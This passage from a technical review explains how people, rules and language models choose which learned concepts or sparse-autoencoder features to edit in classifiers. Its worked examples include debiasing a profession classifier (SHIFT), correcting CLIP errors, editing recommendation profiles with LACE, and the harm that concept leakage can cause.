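| Model's label right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Model's label wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues also grouped the decisions people made with editable explanations by how the edits affected the label. When a wrong label stayed the same after the edits, people correctly rejected it only 52.6% of the time. They rejected it 65.4% of the time when an edit changed the label to the right species, and 62.1% when edits produced only other wrong labels. A changed label may have made people suspicious even if the new one was no better. That suspicion could also do harm, since people accepted a right label 90.8% of the time when it stayed the same and only 75.2% when an edit changed it.

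People can thus use an edit to test the model, and they seem to trust a label more when the edit doesn't change it. That is a mistake when no available edit could have corrected the label. For example, if the true species is missing from the 50 retrieved photographs, the classifier can't predict it whichever patches a person selects. Nguyen and colleagues also note that most birds were clearly visible and near the centre, so the classifier was often already using the right part of the image.

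The comparison between patches and concepts is limited because selecting the patch over a bird's beak makes the classifier use that area but can't supply the fact that the beak is orange. Participants in the sparrow task could supply such facts, but editing still made no clear difference to the accuracy of the group as a whole.

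## Experts and language models choose among learned features

Participants in the sparrow experiment chose among six concepts, and the instructions explained each one. An algorithm can also discover concepts inside a trained network, but they come as thousands of numbered, unnamed features. Anyone editing the model has to work out what a feature means before deciding whether to change it.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

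Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so its meaning is hard to guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on this input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty, λ × Σ|fᵢ|, which keeps most features at or near zero on any one input. No one specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. In the 2024 experiments, ε accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and editing features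 can't change that part.

Suppressing a feature sets fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activations. The rest of the network then runs on the changed list.

Suppose CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a shared space, is given a picture of a banana with the word "zebra" written on it. A feature for written words adds 0.4 to the score for "banana" and 3.6 to the score for "zebra". A feature for yellow fruit adds 2.4 to "banana" and 0.3 to "zebra".

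| Edit | Banana vs zebra score | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 vs 3.9 | zebra |
| Suppress written words | 2.4 vs 0.3 | banana |
| Double yellow fruit | 5.2 vs 4.2 | banana |

Both edits correct the label, but doubling the fruit feature leaves the misleading word feature active and only outweighs it. If larger lettering made the word feature twice as active, it would outweigh the doubled fruit feature, 7.8 to 5.6. Suppressing the word feature would still work, but it would do harm on a photograph of a street sign, where the writing matters.

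### Eight experts correct an image model

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) had eight machine-learning researchers and engineers try such edits on CLIP. Only one had done this before. In the first task, words written over a picture misled the model. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's prediction towards a lower-status job, for example from doctor to nurse.

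Each task had two cases, and participants saw the true label and the model's prediction. A table ranked the features by attribution, R = a × ∂y/∂a, where a is the feature's activation and y is the model's output. The largest-contribution-first rule scores concepts similarly. For each feature, the screen showed the images that activated it most and a short description, which the tool chose automatically by comparing those images with candidate phrases in CLIP's shared image-text space.

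Participants first looked for the cause of each error without being able to change anything. They then got a slider m that changed a feature's activation from a to a × (1 + m), so −1 removed the feature and +1 doubled its activation. A correction succeeded if it made the model give the right label for the picture on the screen.

| | Written words | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
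| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the label | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The perfect success rate is a poor measure of how well participants chose, because they knew the right label and could keep trying until it appeared. One participant succeeded at the first task on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the feature behind it. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both faults were easy to see in the pictures and that success on subtler ones might be much lower. Participants may have needed fewer attempts in the second task because of practice, since it always followed the first.

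Seven participants suppressed features they suspected, and two strengthened features they wanted the model to use. One did both, removing text features and then boosting banana features. The interface may have encouraged suppression, because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong label.

The same ranking could have been used to compare the participants with a simple rule that suppresses the top-ranked feature. This rule would have worked on the paper's example of a skin photograph with the word "regular" written over it, where the top feature responded to text. In the paper's example of the gender task, however, the rule would have suppressed a stethoscope feature, with an attribution of 20.6, instead of the "woman" feature, with 7.1. A stethoscope is a reasonable clue to a medical job, so a person who understands the task would be more likely to keep it. The study did not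 test such a rule, so it can't show how often this understanding makes a difference.

Part of the difficulty for participants was working out what the features meant. Seven valued the example images, but four found the descriptions confusing. Only one understood what the slider did, while others thought it changed the model's weights or retrained it. Their success shows that people can correct a label without accurately understanding the edit they are making.

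Seven of the eight participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one feature could affect others, and two worried that too much editing could make the model worse overall. Three pointed out that correcting one picture doesn't show that the same edit works on other pictures. One participant suggested displaying a global score next to each local correction, so users could see how much it hurt performance on other inputs. Another considered the method too uncertain for medical use.

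### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The experts' edits were local, each affecting one picture. SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses features for a global edit. They tested it on a classifier that labels the subject of a short biography as a professor or a nurse.

In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier that recognised only gender would therefore get every training example right, so the mistake could not be detected from the training labels. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

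The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT works in four steps:

1. An algorithm estimates how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the probability of the correct label, and keeps the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. A person reads the texts that activate each feature most, and the words whose probability changes most without it, and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
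3. The irrelevant features are set to zero for every input.
4. As an optional last step, the classifier is retrained on the original, biased data with those features still switched off.

The researchers judged the features themselves and removed 55 of the 67. One removed feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept responded to nursing terms such as "RN".

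The table shows accuracy on the test data. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The random baseline comes from a later version of the paper.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
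| Classifier limited to 20 named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Researchers' removals (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle's choice of 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle's choice of 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The feature oracle used balanced data to remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Without such data, the researchers matched its overall accuracy and scored 13 points higher on the worst group. They could do better because the oracle selected features only by their effect on gender, even if those features also helped to recognise the profession. Like the greedy oracle in the pruning study, the feature oracle is a strong comparison method but not an upper limit.

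The random baseline is much too weak to show how good the researchers' judgement was. If its 55 features had come from the same 67, about 45 on average would have matched the researchers' choices, and removing them would almost certainly have changed the results. Since the baseline had practically no effect, its features must have come mostly from the many thousands of others. The comparison therefore shows only that the 67 features mattered, which the algorithm had already established. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would be a fairer baseline, and removing all 67 would be another.

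The judges also had an advantage over ordinary users because they had built the dataset around gender and so knew which signal to remove. SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the unwanted signal beforehand, so a stricter test would use people told only that the classifier should recognise professions.

Features in this task were also unusually easy to interpret. In a separate test, machine-learning researchers, who didn't choose any edits, rated the interpretability of features and individual neurons from 0 to 100. The most influential features in the profession task scored 81.5 on average, its most influential neurons 36.0, and random features 52.8. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant.

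The later version repeated the experiment with a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers removed 43 of 46 features. Profession accuracy rose from 67.7% to 76.0%, compared with 80.8% for the oracle's choices and 90.2% for a classifier limited to named concepts. Retraining on biographies in which gender still predicted the profession raised accuracy to 95.0%, the same as training on balanced data, and did not bring the bias back.

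The named concepts in these comparisons were 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". Choosing them also took human knowledge, but the researchers used it before training to choose the classifier's inputs. This works when people can list the relevant concepts in advance. Learned features are more useful when people can't, or when they don't suspect what the model has learned.

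The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the biographies are too simple to validate the method. Given the same information as SHIFT, someone could match its performance by deleting gendered words from the text. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and the SHIFT experiment still shows that removing features can have the intended effect. But it doesn't show that the task requires an autoencoder, or that people could find an unwanted signal harder to recognise than words like "she".

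### Scripts and language models as judges

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, one of which is an automatic version of SHIFT. A script starts with a biased classifier, removes a fixed number of features and records how much better the classifier recognises the intended property. If an autoencoder has separated gender from profession, removing a few gender features should be enough to correct the classifier.

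SHIFT and SAEBench differ in purpose as well as in who chooses the features. In SHIFT, a person chooses which features to remove and how many. SAEBench tests set sizes from 5 to 500, and its main results use 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for manual analysis. A high SAEBench score shows that the autoencoder isolates the unwanted property well, but not that a person would have removed the same features.

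SAEBench also uses a language model to judge how interpretable features are. The model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then gets other texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score.

Including texts that don't activate the feature avoids part of the problem with the ratings in the CBM-HNMU study, where volunteers saw only removed concepts. But random texts are an easy test, because few will be close enough to the feature's meaning to show that a description is too broad.

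The language models can also make the score vary. To measure this, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeats the scoring with the same 1,000 features each time, so differences between runs can't come from drawing different features.

SHIFT's judges had to assess both whether a feature was interpretable and whether it was relevant to the classifier's purpose. A feature described as "words about women" might predict new texts perfectly and receive a high score even if the classifier should not use it, so someone still has to compare the description with the classifier's purpose. The scores also cannot be compared with the human ratings from 2024 to see how well people and language models agree, because those ratings covered a different network and used another scale.

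### A vision-language model edits the weights

In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) used vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to guide changes to the weights between discovered concepts and classes.

They found the concepts by approximating a matrix of activations A as the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ U × Cᵀ, with no negative entries in either. C contains the concept vectors, and U records how much of each concept an image contains. This method serves much the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder, with different constraints. A concept's value for a new image is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's activations, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction.

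The concepts have no names, so the researchers represent each one by the image crops that match it best. They tested some concepts by removing part of a picture. Removing the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw lowered the value of the matching concept from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

Almost every concept has some similarity to every image, so nearly all of them influence each prediction. The researchers therefore added a selection rule that subtracts a learned threshold from each similarity value and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet in 2024, this left an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts per image. Accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 79.6% without the rule and 80.9% for the original network. In the revised version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025), the best rule kept a fixed number of the closest matches and used 42 concepts per image.

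Anyone trying to explain a mistake then has a few dozen concepts to examine instead of thousands, although the reduction was smaller for birds, where the 2024 rule kept 81 of 200. The editor still has to choose among the remaining concepts, because the rule selects those that match the image, whether or not they are relevant to the class. If a dog is clearly visible beside a table, the rule may well keep the dog concept.

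Changing a weight is a global edit, so correcting one mistake can cause others, as the crow example showed. Schrodi and colleagues present the edits as a demonstration that vision-language models can help correct errors. Showing that such a model chooses well would require comparing its edits with random edits of the same size and with a person's edits, on images other than those that prompted the edits. The revised paper also includes a user study, but its purpose is to show that people can interpret the concepts, which is a separate claim that needs separate evidence.

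### Features that are hard to interpret or have little effect

Even a well-informed expert or language model can choose only from the features that are available. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) examined all 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations.

They scored interpretability by how closely a feature's activity matched one of 1,197 visual concepts, and named the feature after that concept. To measure steerability (how well a feature controls the output), they used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it a blank white image, forced one feature to a fixed value and asked for a one-word description. The closer LLaVA's answer was in meaning to the feature's name, the higher the score.

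| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Only 18.8% of features scored high on both, where "high" means above the average for these features. The table therefore doesn't show how many features are useful in absolute terms. If each average split the features in half and the two scores were unrelated, a quarter would be high on both, however good the autoencoder was.

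Among the features with high interpretability, 49% also had high steerability, compared with 41% of the other features. A clear meaning is therefore only slight evidence that changing a feature will have much effect, so a person or language model that picks features by their descriptions alone will often pick ones that do little.

The steerability score can underrate a feature that controls the output reliably but has the wrong name, because LLaVA's answer won't match that name. The test also switches features on in an empty picture, while most of the experts working with CLIP switched them off in real ones. A feature too weak to make LLaVA say "dog" might still change a close decision when someone removes it.

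Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10–15% of CLIP features could be steered meaningfully, yet all of their own participants succeeded. One likely reason is that their table ranked features by attribution for each image, so those likely to matter appeared near the top. Calculating features' effects before judging their meanings, as SHIFT also does, avoids much of the effort of interpreting features that matter little.

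Ranking features doesn't help if the autoencoder has no feature for the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues found features for 96.3% of the 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 72.8% and 55.3% of two larger lists based on ImageNet, even though they had trained the autoencoder on ImageNet photographs. Someone who correctly suspects that the model relies on a missing concept can't suppress it directly. The participants in the pruning study may have had the same problem with televisions and fireplaces.

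To address this, they delete the features with the lowest combined scores and add concepts that the user has named. This improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, averaged over the models and measures they tested. The method gives part of the choice back to people, who have to say in advance which concepts they expect to need.

### Giving both the same features

People judged the features in the SHIFT experiment. A vision-language model helped make the weight edits, which involved a different network and task. Neither result shows whether a person or a language model would choose better from the same list of features.

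SHIFT's judges supplied the knowledge that gender is not part of what makes someone a nurse. An algorithm with only the activations and training labels could not have discovered this, because gender predicted those labels perfectly. A language model could very probably supply this knowledge too, as long as someone explains what the classifier is for. The objection that automatic selection lacks background knowledge is therefore much weaker for language models than for rules that use only gradients or uncertainty. A language model would still lack facts that nobody had given it, such as one hospital's practice of photographing suspicious moles next to a ruler.

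The SHIFT experiment would be a convenient starting point for comparing people and a language model directly, since Marks and colleagues published their code, data and autoencoders. Both could judge the same 67 features from the same example texts and task description, with no mention of gender. Researchers could then remove the features each selected and compare the resulting classifiers on the balanced biographies, with random draws from the 67 as the baseline.

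If an expert and a language model each removed 55 of the 67 features, it would be better to measure their agreement on the 12 that each kept, because two random choosers would share most of their removals but only about two of the features they kept. The comparison would also need a harder task than the biographies, with an unwanted signal that neither could spot by looking for words like "she" and "husband".

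## Why a person can choose better than a rule, and when not

People may choose better than a rule because they know things missing from the training data or know what they want the model to do. Experiments give some support to both explanations. But this knowledge can be useless or harmful when a concept does something in the model that its name doesn't suggest.

### A cat next to every keyboard

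One model in the pruning study had learned about keyboards only from photographs that also showed a cat. A toy version shows why a rule might keep the misleading concept:

keyboard score = 2 × keys + 2 × cat

The model classifies a photograph as a keyboard if its score is above 2.5. The two validation photographs come from the same source as the training data, so both include a cat. The two test photographs come from an office without cats. All four show keyboards. The edit sets the weight of "cat" to zero and raises the weight of "keys" to 4, which keeps the total weight the same.

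| Photograph | Values for keys, cat | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation 1 | 0.8, 1 | 3.6 (right) | 3.2 (right) |
| Validation 2 | 0.6, 1 | 3.2 (right) | 2.4 (wrong) |
| Test 1 | 0.8, 0 | 1.6 (wrong) | 3.2 (right) |
| Test 2 | 0.6, 0 | 1.2 (wrong) | 2.4 (wrong) |

The edit lowers validation accuracy from two out of two to one, and raises test accuracy from zero out of two to one. A rule that keeps whichever version does better on the validation photographs will keep "cat", but a person removes it because a cat is not part of a keyboard. A rule with access to the test photographs would remove it too, so the person's knowledge makes up for data that the first rule lacks.

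A more varied validation set would also help the rule, but it might have to be much more varied. The unedited model is right on every keyboard with a cat and wrong on every keyboard without one, while the edited model is right on half of each. A rule that compares overall accuracy would therefore remove "cat" only if more than half of the validation photographs had no cat. A rule that scored the two kinds of photograph separately and compared each model's worse score would need far fewer photographs without a cat, but someone would first have to think of sorting the photographs by whether they show one.

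The person can still make a mistake after choosing the right concept. Someone who checks the edit on the validation photographs will see accuracy fall by half and may undo it. Removing "cat" without raising the weight of "keys" would leave every score at 1.6 or 1.2, so the model would reject all four keyboards.

The choice also depends on where people will use the model. If cats also sit next to keyboards there, removing "cat" only does harm. General knowledge may not be enough to decide. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also mention a photo collection in which wine glasses often appear with dining tables. Wine glasses do stand on tables, so most people would probably keep "dining table" as a clue, but a model that relied on it could miss a glass in someone's hand.

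### The same trade-off in text classifiers

The pruning study didn't report accuracy on photographs like those in training, so it can't show whether people's edits involve this trade-off, but an earlier experiment on text can. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowdworkers about the features of small neural networks, 30 per network. For each feature, workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most.

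Ten workers chose the class that each cloud fitted, or answered that it could be either. The researchers switched a feature off if the majority's answer didn't match the class the feature supported in the model. They then retrained the network's last layer on the original data. The workers therefore judged only what each feature meant, and a fixed rule determined which features to remove by comparing those answers with the model's weights.

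One set of networks learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an archive of online discussions. Many of the features for atheism had learned people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, which are useless outside that archive. In the 2020 test, the workers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The networks' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the archive but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. A rule that accepts an edit only if it improves results on the archive would have rejected this one.

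The improvement was much smaller when there was less to fix. For networks trained on clothing reviews, the 2020 answers led to six features being switched off, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music.

Neither test included random removal or an automatic method. A script that recognises people's names could probably have found many of the bad atheism features, and a language model told the classifier's purpose might have too. The results suggest that outside knowledge helps, but they don't show that it has to come from a person.

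Another experiment in the paper tests the workers' judgement better. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the features by the workers' ratings and switched off a third at a time. The table gives the F1 scores from 2020.

| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
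| Ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Each edit removed the same number of features, and removing those the workers ranked higher caused larger losses. The workers could therefore tell more useful features from less useful ones, although even the worst-rated features were worth keeping for the product reviews.

The crowdworkers who selected bird concepts did worse than chance. The workers in the text experiment did better, but unlike the bird workers, they knew the classes and saw examples of what activated each feature, and the researchers combined ten answers. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

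### Knowing what one wants

A recommendation system has to predict what people want based on what they have read or saved before. They may have since lost interest in a subject, and only they can say so. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) introduces LACE, a concept model that lets users tell the system when this happens.

LACE compares the sentences in a person's saved papers with a large list of phrases and builds a profile from the closest matches, such as "sentiment analysis". It then assigns each sentence mainly to the few concepts that best fit that sentence. A concept's value is the weighted average of its sentences' embeddings, so two people with the same concept can get different recommendations. If a user deselects a concept, LACE ignores its value when ranking new papers. Users can also select only the concepts they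 want, or add, delete and rename concepts.

Twenty computer science researchers tried LACE and a comparison system in 2023. The comparison system had no concepts, but users could exclude papers from the set it based its recommendations on. The table shows how well each system ranked papers the participants wanted to save. The first row measures how near the top the first such paper appeared, and the other rows weight wanted papers more heavily when they are higher in the list.

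| Ranking score | LACE before and after edits | Gain | Comparison before and after edits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wanted paper | 70.8 → 90.0 | 27% | 67.0 → 85.4 | 27% |
| Top 5 | 50.9 → 74.8 | 47% | 48.3 → 67.5 | 40% |
| Top 20 | 71.7 → 86.2 | 20% | 69.2 → 82.0 | 19% |

Users' edits improved LACE's recommendations by 20 to 47%. These gains came mostly from users stating their preferences rather than fixing errors. They had already cleaned up their profiles before seeing the first recommendations, deleting about five redundant or wrong concepts and adding about one. Afterwards, they selected or deselected concepts about seven times on average and rarely added new ones.

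The comparison system gained almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants evidently knew what they wanted and could express it by choosing either concepts or papers. The study gives good evidence that people's knowledge of their own aims is useful, but little evidence that choosing named concepts is a better way to express those aims than choosing papers.

The size of the gains also depends on the study's design. Mysore and colleagues built each starting set partly from automatically collected papers, so that it would include some that the participant didn't want. Participants, who were the right people to ask, judged the recommendations, but they knew which lists followed their edits and may have judged those more generously. The user study didn't compare their edits with random or automatic ones, so it doesn't show how much a rule could have gained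 from the same starting papers. When the researchers simulated selecting or deselecting single concepts in a separate test, those concepts appeared more or less often in the recommended papers, as intended. This shows that LACE follows such edits, but not that a rule could have picked the ones a participant wanted.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* took these gains as a sign that people might get similar benefits from editing image models. That is doubtful, because a researcher who deselects "sentiment analysis" is only stating which papers they don't want, while a doctor who switches off a skin concept is making a factual judgment about the skin, which can be wrong.

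Later systems try to require fewer edits and give each one more effect, since knowing one's aims is of little use if an edit changes only a profile page. In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*, Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025) use a model to identify which searches need personalising, so that users have to edit their profiles only for those. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender in everyday use that gives users' edits lasting priority over the interests it infers. In randomised tests, adding an interest affected a user's recommendations partly by changing which items the system found and partly by changing where it placed and ranked them.

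### Deciding that gender should not count

An aim can also be to limit what a model may use. In their second experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in two kinds of classifier, one that separated biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses and one that detected abusive posts. They told the workers not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class.

The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. They took the differences between the overall false positive rate and the rates for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, and added them up. They did the same for false negatives. A total of zero means the rates are equal. The table shows the 2020 results, including a second pass in which one annotator switched off every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

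| | Original | Workers' answers | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: false-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: false-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts: false-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive posts: false-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive posts: F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

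A rule that maximised F1 would have rejected all four edits. The loss in F1 was small for the biographies, and many people would accept it to reduce bias, but only someone who has decided that bias matters can make that choice.

For the abusive posts, though, the workers' answers increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers correctly judged these phrases relevant to abuse, so the features stayed on. Each feature could only be kept or removed whole, so there was no way to keep its response to abuse and remove its response to gender. Retraining the last layer on the biased data may then have made the model depend more on these features.

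The second pass worked better than the workers' feature-by-feature answers on both datasets, but it followed a mechanical policy that required almost no human judgement. People chose the aim, but a script could then have checked each feature's main phrases against the list of 37 gendered words that the researchers had already used to find texts for measuring bias. The researchers wrote the policy after seeing the first results, so it still needs a test on new data.

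### A correct edit can clash with leaked information

Even a person with the right knowledge and a clear aim can fail if the model has concept leakage. Leakage is most likely when the concept list is incomplete, so that the true concept values don't determine the label. The model can then become more accurate by passing the missing information to the label predictor, either inside the concept values or through a side channel, like the second predictor in the hybrid post-hoc model.

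Suppose a model grades a knee as

grade = joint narrowing + z

where z comes directly from the X-ray through a side channel. The model misses the narrowing and gives it a value of 0, but z has picked up the same narrowing and equals 1. The predicted grade of 1 is right. A radiologist then notices the missed concept and corrects it to 1. The side channel doesn't change, so the model counts the narrowing twice and predicts a grade of 2. The radiologist chose the right concept and entered the right value, and the result got worse.

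Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this intervention harm. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define it as

harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before any correction

Harm can occur after correcting every concept or after correcting only some. The second kind matters more in practice, because people usually check only a few.

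Researchers disagree about whether leakage is bad in itself. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models with incomplete concept lists need some leakage to be accurate. It also argues that people can still correct these models if corrections don't destroy the leaked information and if the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the model. The knee model doesn't meet the second condition, because z also contains information about the narrowing.

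Verghese and colleagues prove that conditions of this kind do not ensure that correcting a concept reduces error. They construct cases in which each concept's information is exactly where it should be and the side channel contains almost everything else relevant to the label, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. The correction changes how the label predictor uses the side channel, so removing one error introduces another. The proof does not show how common such cases are. In their experiments, corrections did more harm when concept lists were less complete.

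A common remedy is to train the model to predict well once every concept is correct. This reduced harm after full correction but didn't reliably prevent it after partial correction. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Together, the two methods made partial corrections harmful much less often, and less harmful when they were, without making the model less accurate.

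Measuring leakage before deployment could warn users, but a low score can mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. A third type scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and hardly uses its concepts.

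### Unfamiliar inputs can spoil the corrections

A person's knowledge should be most useful when a model meets inputs unlike its training data. A radiologist, for example, can often read a noisy X-ray that the model misclassifies. But *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that many newer concept models make poor use of corrections on such inputs.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' main example is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number. When someone marks a concept as present, the model switches to its "present" vector. The model computes that vector from the image, so the vector also carries other information about the image. This extra information makes up for missing concepts on familiar images, but on noisy images it becomes misleading, and it remains even after someone corrects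 every concept. They call this problem leakage poisoning. The leaked information that causes it by surviving a correction is also the advantage cited in the defence of leakage.

An ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't have the problem, because a correction replaces its estimate of a concept with a fixed value such as 0 or 1. Once every concept is correct, noisy and clean images give the same accuracy, though that accuracy may be low if the list lacks important concepts.

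Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to get both benefits by giving each concept a fixed vector and adding image-specific information according to the model's confidence:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − uncertainty) × image-specific vector

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model keeps about 92% of the image-specific vector when it estimates a concept's probability at 0.99, but only 3% at 0.6. Correcting concepts in this model substantially improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The method relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar inputs, so a confident mistake could still let misleading information through, just as a rule that selects uncertain concepts can miss such a mistake.

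### Concepts that change together

Correlated concepts can defeat a sensible choice without any leakage. Suppose that "keys" and "letters" always had equal values in training and the model learned

keyboard score = 5 × keys − 3 × letters

The model's keyboard score, 5 × keys − 3 × letters, equaled 2 × keys in training because the two concepts always had the same value. In a dark photograph, the model estimates 0.5 for both concepts, although both are fully present, so the score is 1.0. Correcting both raises it to 2.0, but correcting only "letters" lowers it to −0.5. A person reading the name "letters" would have no reason to expect that the concept counts against a keyboard.

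A penalty on large weights makes such pairs less likely, since the penalty is larger for weights of 5 and −3 than for a single weight of 2. The model may then put all the weight on "keys", and correcting "letters" would have no effect. A rule that recomputes the score can detect both problems, but a person who reads only the names can't.

Removing a concept also has less effect when a correlated concept remains. Suppose the keyboard score is 2 × keys + 1 × cat + 1 × fur, and a person removes "cat" but overlooks "fur". A cat used to add 2 points and still adds 1 through "fur". Rescaling the remaining weights to the old total of 4 raises the weight of "fur" to 1.33, which restores a third of the influence the person removed.

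### Names that mislead and lists that are too long

People choose by what they think a concept means, so they need an accurate description of what it does in the model. The text experiment partly tested this. The word clouds showed the exact phrases that had activated a feature in the first type of network, but the researchers could only estimate which words mattered in a second type, which reads texts word by word in both directions.

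The workers' ratings were less useful for the second type. In a 2020 test on restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features they rated best lowered F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the ten they rated in the middle lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds described these features inaccurately. The features also duplicated one another, so removing any ten made little difference, and even good ratings might have looked poor.

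Concept names are more likely to mislead people in specialised fields. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warned in 2022 that CLIP represents everyday concepts such as "red" and "thorns" well but is less reliable for medical ones such as "blue whitish veils". If CLIP's direction for that phrase responds to something else, a dermatologist who relies on the phrase's medical meaning could choose a worse edit than a rule that ignores names and measures each concept's effect.

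Rules also become more practical than human selection as models grow, because people have more features to check. With 30 features and ten workers, checking one network in the text experiment took 300 answers. BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 features before its last layer, so checking it the same way would take 7,680 answers. Putting concepts in a scrollable list, as the skin and blackjack studies did, makes the screen tidier but doesn't reduce the number to check.

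LACE instead lets an algorithm make a shortlist. For scientific papers in the 2023 tests, the algorithm selected each profile from about 116,000 phrases, too many for a person to read through. Users could then type in a concept the algorithm had missed, which the volunteers in the pruning study couldn't do.
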